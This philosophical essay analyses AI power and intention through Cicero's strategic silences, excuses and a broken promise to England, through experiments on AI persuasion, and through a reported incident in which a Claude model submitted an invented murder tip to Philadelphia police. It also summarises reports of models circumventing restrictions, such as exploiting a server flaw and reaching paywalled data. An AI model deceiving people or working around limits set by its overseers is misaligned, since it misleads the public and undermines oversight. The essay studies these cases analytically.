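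These results make it unlikely that Cicero won mainly by persuading people, though they may understate how much its messages mattered. Copies of Cicero persuaded one another only 7% of the time, so games between them are a poor guide to how its messages affect people. The test of persuasion also counts only changes of plan. If Italy already planned to support Austria, a friendly message that kept Italy from reconsidering would not count, although keeping an ally is as useful as gaining one. This is the kind of power Morriss's gardener has over whether her plants get water.

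Tactical strength gave Cicero another kind of power over its opponents. When its armies took a player's territory, she lost options she wanted to keep, even if she resisted. That satisfies Weber's definition as far as anything in a board game can, if a program can have a will. But a strong chess player has this kind of power too, and Cicero was also supposed to influence people through negotiation. When it tried to change players' minds, it produced the effect it planned about one time in nine. By Russell's measure this is some power, but less than the human players had over one another.

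### Silence, excuses and false promises

Cicero's silences were among its most effective communication. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the program, explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that when Cicero planned to attack someone, the language model drafted messages that were honest about the plan. The filter rejected all of them because sending them would have put Cicero at a disadvantage, so the victim heard nothing. After a move that an ally would dislike, Cicero quite often opened the next round of talks by apologising and saying it would have changed its orders if it had seen the ally's message in time. Players often accepted this and kept working with it, unless it used the excuse on the same person twice.

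The garage fire test gives different results for the silence and the excuse. If the victim had been certain to suspect nothing, no matter what Cicero wrote, it would have been pointless for the filter to block the honest drafts. Keeping her in the dark was therefore a means to the attack, so by this test Cicero intended it. The language model had probably picked up the excuse, as Zijlstra presumes, from human players, who often say this sort of thing after a silence. If so, the program did not choose the excuse in order to win forgiveness, and the forgiveness was a lucky by-product.

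Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, think Cicero did much worse than keep quiet. In one game transcript they found, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany. They call this premeditated deception. In another case, a player asked Cicero where it had been after its computers were down for ten minutes, and it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

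Cicero's developers had already given a different account of its honesty in December 2022, when they answered questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official. They said the program did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents, and broke its word only when it changed its plans after sending a message. One of them, who had watched its internal plans during games, said it meant its messages when it sent them. Park and colleagues respond to this kind of defence by arguing that a change of mind cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero approached England only after making the plan with Germany.

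They are right that the order of events rules out that excuse, but the promise to England might still not have been part of a plan to mislead her. Bakhtin and colleagues admit that Cicero sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans, and in a small test, the filter for such contradictions caught only 65% of them. The promise might have been a friendly sentence that the filter missed. The transcript would look the same either way, so we could tell which it was only from the logged intents.

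The innocent explanation is much more likely for Cicero's message about a girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that Cicero's goal was to win by building trust, but its intents consisted only of moves on the board, and it did not model the long-term effects of its messages on trust, so nothing in its plans could have been about a girlfriend. The language model was probably writing what people write when someone asks where they have been.

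Park and colleagues can accept this and still charge Cicero with deception, because they define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and deliberately do not require the system to have beliefs or goals. This definition is sensible for a regulator, who has to protect people from false beliefs whatever produced them. It is too broad for an intentionalist about power, because it does not distinguish the blocked warning, which served Cicero's plan, from the remark about a girlfriend, which served no plan.

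Cicero also seems to have broken commitments less often than people did. Wongkamjan and colleagues detected a broken commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the cases their software flagged were real, so the exact figures are unreliable. Yet people suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. That suspicion may partly explain why it persuaded so few of them.

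### Language models that change people's minds on instruction

Cicero is a poor guide to how persuasive AI systems are now. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and, in most conditions, what kind of strategy to use. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the model moved them 9.4 points towards the position compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

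In one part of this experiment, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief. At each turn, the first model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. Unlike Cicero, whose filter only threw out messages that would do harm, this system chose each message for its predicted effect on the reader. The method made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and brought a small one about level with a version of GPT-4o.

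The design resembles an engagement-ranked feed, except that the predicted reaction is a change of opinion. The system selects for that change, so it is not a side effect. If a functional goal is enough for intention, the system's effects on people's political beliefs are intended.

The more persuasive systems also tended to make more false claims. For example, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to argue from facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims seem to be a side effect of making many claims quickly. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, and across all conditions the number of claims mattered for persuasion but their falsity did not.

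AI systems have also overtaken human persuaders since Cicero. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid people with different levels of skill to argue for the same positions as AI systems, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. The table shows how much each group shifted participants' agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems shifted it.

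| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect.

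Dahl's definition concerns what people do, and agreeing with a statement in a survey is not much of an action. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Talking to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates shifted people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. A change in candidate preference is closer to a vote than survey agreement is, but it is still not a vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured real behaviour in experiments with 14,779 people. Talking to a model raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. In a comparison with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the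 charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over a neutral chat, while the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, raised it by about 7 pence.

The petition study found no correlation between a model's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. So a system that can change what people say they believe may have little power over what they do, and vice versa. This is another reason to ask which effect a system aims at before saying how much power it has.

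All these effects depend on people being willing to keep talking. The participants had signed up for a paid study, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that those in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, most people would probably not spend 15 minutes arguing with a program about housing policy. The systems still have a capacity to persuade even if they need a willing audience, as good speakers do, but this need makes them less powerful than the figures alone suggest.

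### Whether the intention belongs only to the instructor

In each of these experiments, researchers chose the model's goal. An intentionalist can therefore say that the researchers intended the change of opinion and that the model was their instrument, like a leaflet. On this view, the experiments show how much power AI gives its users, but not whether it has any power of its own.

But the canvassers in the donation experiment also carried out instructions. The researchers picked the charity and told the canvassers, who earned £140 an hour, to seek donations. Nobody would conclude from this that the canvassers intended nothing. A canvasser who takes the job makes the donation her aim for the next ten minutes, whatever she privately thinks of the charity. She then forms many smaller intentions that her employer doesn't know about. When someone says that charities waste money, for example,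 she decides to explain what a pound can buy, intending to remove that doubt.

A model that handles the same doubt does something similar. The researchers intended people to donate, but they had no intention about this person's worry because they did not know about it. If anything aimed to remove that worry, it was the model. A leaflet cannot respond to one reader's worry, since its writer has to guess readers' objections in advance. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Part of the difference may be that a conversation contains more information, but the model could also answer what people actually said.

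The comparison between a model and a canvasser is less convincing when it comes to their reasons for pursuing the aim. The canvasser wants her wages, and she could refuse to collect for a cause she despised. A model usually takes whichever side its instructions name. But organisers of debating competitions also assign sides, and a debater who disagrees with her side still intends to persuade the judges. That intention is hers even though the organisers chose what she would argue. Some models also refuse some requests, though their developers largely determine which.

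A better version of the objection is that there may be little evidence that the model has taken up the aim at all. The canvasser's behaviour leaves little doubt about her aim, but a model might only be producing the kind of text that usually follows a request to be persuasive, as Cicero's language model produced excuses. One test would be to have the listener say halfway through that she now agrees. If the model is trying to get her to agree, it should stop arguing or try to keep her from wavering. If it carries on listing statistics as before, it was probably imitating an advocate rather than acting as one. The system that chose each reply by its predicted effect is easier to judge, because its design shows what it selects for.

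Even if the model also has the intention, the instructor still has hers. Suppose a campaign manager has a model argue for a new railway in conversations with ten thousand voters. If she changed her mind, the model would argue against it the next day and the voters would move the other way. She decides which side the model argues for, so she has power over what the voters come to think. The model determines how each conversation goes, including which doubts it answers and with what arguments. Its power is like that of a skilled press officer whose minister decides the policy.

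Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mainly discuss how persuasive AI might shift power among people. Power could go to whoever can afford the best systems or, if everyone can use them, to the companies that build them, since a company can decide which positions its models won't defend. Both seem likely, and in either case the model could still have some power of its own, just as a party that hires the best speakers gains power without the speakers losing theirs.

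The objection from instructed goals is even weaker for Cicero. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers' instructions specified the effect on people, so the researchers at least share the intention. Cicero's designers gave it the goal of winning at Diplomacy. They did not tell it to enlist an Italian army's help in Bohemia, and they had no view during the game about what Italy should do. When Cicero got a player to make a move it had planned for her, no one else had planned that move.

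## The false police tip: goals and intentions in language-model agents

When Cicero planned a move for an Italian army, it was pursuing the goal its designers had given it. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, sent the Philadelphia police invented information about a murder. Its developers had not wanted this at all, and the people it affected were not playing a game.

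According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Late on 18 July, it reached a police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips from the public. It falsely wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It then asked the police to get in touch and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the website gave no such description.

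The tip was marked as spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police, who had not known about it, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

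### Whose intention "unintended" refers to

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other incidents. "Unintended" here means that the developers did not intend these actions. But the model had a task, and sending the tip was a way of carrying it out, so the model did intend the tip, at least in the sense that the tip served a functional goal. If only people can have intentions, then the tip was an accident.

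It matters what exactly the model would have intended because, as Anscombe pointed out, an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. A man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it belongs to his neighbour, in which case he does not intentionally saw his neighbour's plank. The model's action likewise has at least two descriptions, "completing an example task" and "misleading the police".

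We can separate the two with the garage fire test, by considering whether an agent would still have acted if the result were going to happen anyway. Suppose another caller was certain to give the detectives the same false story. The model would still have had a reason to submit the form, because it still needed to carry out an example task. But if it had already completed a task on that page, it would have had no reason to submit the form. On this reasoning, the model intended to complete a task and submitted the form as a means, and any false belief it caused was a side effect.

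This assumes that the model was pursuing only the goal in its instructions. The tip's wording somewhat supports that assumption. Someone who wanted to mislead detectives would probably invent a tall man in a green jacket. The model referred to a description that did not exist, which suggests that it was writing the kind of thing people write on such forms, much as Cicero wrote about a girlfriend.

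Suppose a detective had read the tip and spent a day looking for witnesses on that street. The model would have changed what she did, but on Russell's definition it would have exercised no power over her, because it was not trying to make her do anything. Lukes would ask who could have foreseen the wasted day. A company that lets a model submit forms on randomly selected pages can foresee that some will reach people who act on them, so Lukes would attribute any power over the detective to the company. The police seem to have taken the same view, since they addressed their demands to the company.

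### Working around restrictions

The tip is one of the weaker signs of a goal in Anthropic's report. Anthropic sorts the incidents into four categories, one of which is submitting sensitive forms. In the others, Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data meant to require payment or an access token, and got around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Fortune reports that the company classes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

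The model met no obstacle when it sent the tip. By the standard of Bennett's unity condition, a model gives much better evidence of a goal when it meets an obstacle and finds a way around it.

The canvassers in the donation experiment formed smaller intentions that their employer did not know about. The workarounds are a stronger case, because Anthropic did not want the models to complete their tasks in these ways. Similarly, if a manager asks an office worker for some figures and the worker picks the lock of the cabinet that holds them, only the worker intended to pick the lock.

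The workarounds gave the models power mainly over machines. Getting data from a server is a power to do something, but it is not power over a person. The data's owner may lose a fee, but that loss doesn't help the model finish its task, so it is a side effect and, on Russell's definition, not part of the model's power.

### An intention with almost no power

The model that sent the tip had considerable efficacy, one of Dung's dimensions of agency, because it could act on real websites without a human in between. However, the only result was an entry among the spam.

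The model may still have had some power that it failed to exercise. That depends on why the tip went to spam, which ABC News says officials did not explain. If the site reliably catches such messages, the model had no way of reaching a detective. If the tip went to spam by chance, another one might have got through. Even then, a detective can easily ignore a few vague sentences from a stranger. Models changed many people's minds in the persuasion experiments, but those people had agreed to a conversation.

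The tip's largest effects came from its discovery. The police searched their records and issued a statement, and the company notified the police, reported the incident publicly and changed how it trains and tests its models. Many people did things they would not otherwise have done, so on a purely causal reading of Dahl's formula, the model got them to do those things. But none of this helped the model with its task, and losing web access in internal tests made it harder for Claude models to complete similar tasks. In this respect, the effects resemble the film mogul's prison sentence.

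### How hard language models pursue a goal

A single incident cannot show whether a model holds on to a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This is different from success, since a weak swimmer may try as hard as she can and still come last. Their measure is

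GD = (E[R] − E[R<sub>0</sub>]) / (E[R\*] − E[R<sub>0</sub>]).

E[R] is the model's average score, E[R<sub>0</sub>] is the average score from acting at random, and E[R\*] is the average score the model would get by making full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, and the model could average 17 by making full use of its ability to measure. If its towers actually average 16, its goal-directedness is one half.

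To estimate E[R\*], Everitt and colleagues separately tested each ability a task required. The tasks took place in a simple world described in text, with three to five blocks whose heights the model could measure. Each measurement had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height, so a careful builder would measure each block several times.

Most of the eight models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was their only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but then built poorly matched towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Both scored very high on a task in which a fifth of their actions failed at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted them. Carrying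 on despite these setbacks is a modest version of finding another way to a goal when the first is blocked.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of a particular task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not come close to using its full abilities.

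A low score does not show that a model intends nothing. Someone who sets out to clear the garage and gives up after one shelf did intend to clear it. The results raise a harder problem for Morriss's idea that power depends on what an agent would accomplish if it chose to. We assume that a person would try harder if she had a strong enough reason, so we count what she could do with more effort as within her power. If no prompt gets a model to measure the blocks properly, it is unclear whether the model is choosing not to use an ability or lacks that ability in this task.

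The experiment also tested only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have given models other aims, such as keeping answers short or finishing promptly. Gemini 1.5 Pro may therefore have been trading accuracy for speed, as a person with two goals would. Similarly, in the police case, a learned tendency to finish tasks may have outweighed a learned tendency to be honest, though the incident alone cannot show this.

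These models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and current agents keep to a goal through much longer tasks. But an agent that keeps to a goal can still be easy to distract. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped well when researchers changed its task without making it harder, and when it had to achieve one thing in order to achieve another. However, features that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task also affected its behaviour.

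A form that invites visitors to report what they saw is much like such a feature. If the form prompted the tip, the page may explain the model's behaviour better than any plan does. But the model was supposed to find something to do on the page, so following the cue was also a way of pursuing its goal.

### Whether language models prefer some outcomes to others

An agent working on a task favours completing it, at least in the thin sense that its behaviour is directed at that result. But the bedridden godfather's power depended on preferences he had even when he was doing nothing. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models.

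The researchers used 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed the models two descriptions at a time, asked which event they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always chose the first option would count as undecided.

If a model prefers the parrot to a holiday, and the holiday to a new bicycle, but the bicycle to the parrot, no ranking can describe its preferences. A model that chose at random would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so in less than 1%.

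Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to each outcome. Since a model may answer differently when asked again, they treated the utility of an outcome *x* as varying around an average μ<sub>x</sub> with variance σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup>. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)),

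where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is one half, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. This formula described larger models' choices better than smaller ones'.

Two further results bear on whether the preferences are more than a pattern in the answers. In larger models, the researchers could predict the utilities quite accurately from internal activity, which is some evidence for the inner states that List requires. Larger models also tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good outcome. Valuing something as a means is a large part of what an agent needs in order to plan, though it falls short of intending it.

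However, something can rank options coherently without wanting any of them. A shop's price list, for example, ranks thousands of items without a cycle. A language model could produce a coherent ranking by reporting what people generally think is better, and larger models might be more coherent because they have learned this more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' rankings became more alike as the models grew, and suggest that overlapping training data is the reason.

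A preference learned from human writing can still be a real preference, since people also get many of theirs from others. But because models learn from human writing, consistent answers are weak evidence that they favour anything. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) sets a more demanding test with outcomes from the same collection. It arranges the outcomes in ladders, where each step should be a small improvement in one respect, and uses another model to check that it is. A model that favours saving lives should prefer each higher step on a ladder of lives saved. Yet even a model that passed might only be reporting that people prefer to save more lives.

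### How much depends on the question

*Utility Engineering* claims that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that this result came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. It chose "no preference" in every comparison. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared.

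Khan and colleagues conclude that the answers are largely constructed in response to how the question is put. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4o has a settled view about what lives are worth, but it does not quite show that the model is indifferent. An indifferent person who had to choose would pick at random or always pick the first option, and no ranking of countries would emerge. A prejudiced person might well say that all lives are equal when that answer was available. The model seems to have some tendency to choose certain countries, but a tendency that disappears so easily is unlikely to be a preference that others could serve.

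Other questions produced similar instability. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models, reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries in the human surveys. Reversing the order of the answers could therefore make a model seem to hold the views of a different country.

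In another experiment, models compared cover letters that differed in cultural tone, for example individualist or collectivist. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before rating the letters significantly changed its ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions. Describing the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed its ratings on three dimensions.

Some of these changes count against the models more than others. On Abizadeh's account, preferences should respond to reasons, so if an answer changes after the model considers the letters more carefully, that may make it more like a preference. But the order of the answers is not a reason to change one's mind. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) makes the same distinction for choices between short-term and long-term options. A model whose choice flips when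 the options swap places is responding to the form of the question. Across 30 models, changing the labels from a and b to x and y usually made little difference, but some models were strongly biased by order.

This matters for passive power. Suppose a hospital manager asks a model which of two wards needs money more and always follows its answer. If the model would have chosen the other ward had the manager listed it first, then the decision depended on the order of the wards, and it would be a mistake to say that the model was getting its way. Yet the model would appear to pass Abizadeh's welcome test, because what happens varies with what it seems to prefer.

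### Preferences that do not affect behaviour

If a person says she would much rather visit Rome than Leeds, we expect her to work harder to win a week in Rome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven newer models about religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing but, as the title indicates, these preferences did not become incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance on tasks and found no reliable effect.

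A model might fail to do better for a reward because it is already doing its best, or because it has no reason to expect that anyone will deliver the reward. The first explanation would not fit models like those in the block-stacking experiments, which could often have done better than they did. Most likely, a model can rank outcomes very consistently when asked about them without the ranking having much influence on what it does otherwise.

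*Utility Engineering* gives somewhat better evidence of a connection. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time, though these were still only answers to questions. *AI Revealed Preferences* has models choose between real-world tasks instead of descriptions of outcomes, and again finds that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences. It also mentions other work from 2026 that found only moderate coherence in the preferences models' choices reveal. So some preferences may guide choices between tasks even if they do not make a model try harder at a task it already has.

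White and Abizadeh treated favouring as a weaker condition than intending, but it may be harder for language-model agents to meet. There is fairly good evidence that these agents pursue the goals people give them, sometimes more stubbornly than those people would like. There is much less evidence that they have lasting preferences about the world that would lead them to favour an outcome when they are not working on a task. An agent of this kind could have power by acting, but it would be hard to find a model today that has power without acting, as the bedridden godfather does.

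### How the law could treat a machine's intentions

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree about machine minds. Laws against false police reports, for example, usually apply only to people who knew their report was false. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. If a court could consider only what people knew and intended, it might find that someone had been careless, but not that anyone had knowingly made a false report.

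In May 2026, Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who write about law and AI, proposed factors for deciding when a system shows artificial intentionality, while rejecting legal personhood for AI. These positions are compatible because saying that a system acted with a purpose describes how the harm came about, whereas legal personhood would give it capacities such as owning property or being a party to a lawsuit. The law already makes employers pay for some frauds that their employees intended and they did not. An AI system without legal personhood could not be sued as an employee can, so the whole liability would fall on people and companies. That partly answers Lukes's worry that talk of machine power would give companies an excuse.

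The proposal also bears on the argument that power requires a choice for which someone can criticise its holder. If the law can treat a system as having intentions without holding it liable for anything, there can be intention without accountability. An intentionalist may answer that legal categories are often convenient fictions, and that calling a corporation a person does not give it a mind. This is true, so a court's finding that a model acted with intent would not refute the claim that AI systems have no intentions. But the finding would have to rest on evidence about the model's behaviour, and an intentionalist should look at that evidence.

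In one respect, the evidence about a model can be better than any evidence about a human defendant. Investigators can give a model the same page many times and change one thing, which they can't do with a person's past. For example, they could replace the police form with a copy and tell the model that nobody will ever read it. If the model submitted the false tip just as often, that would be strong evidence that it was never trying to mislead the police.
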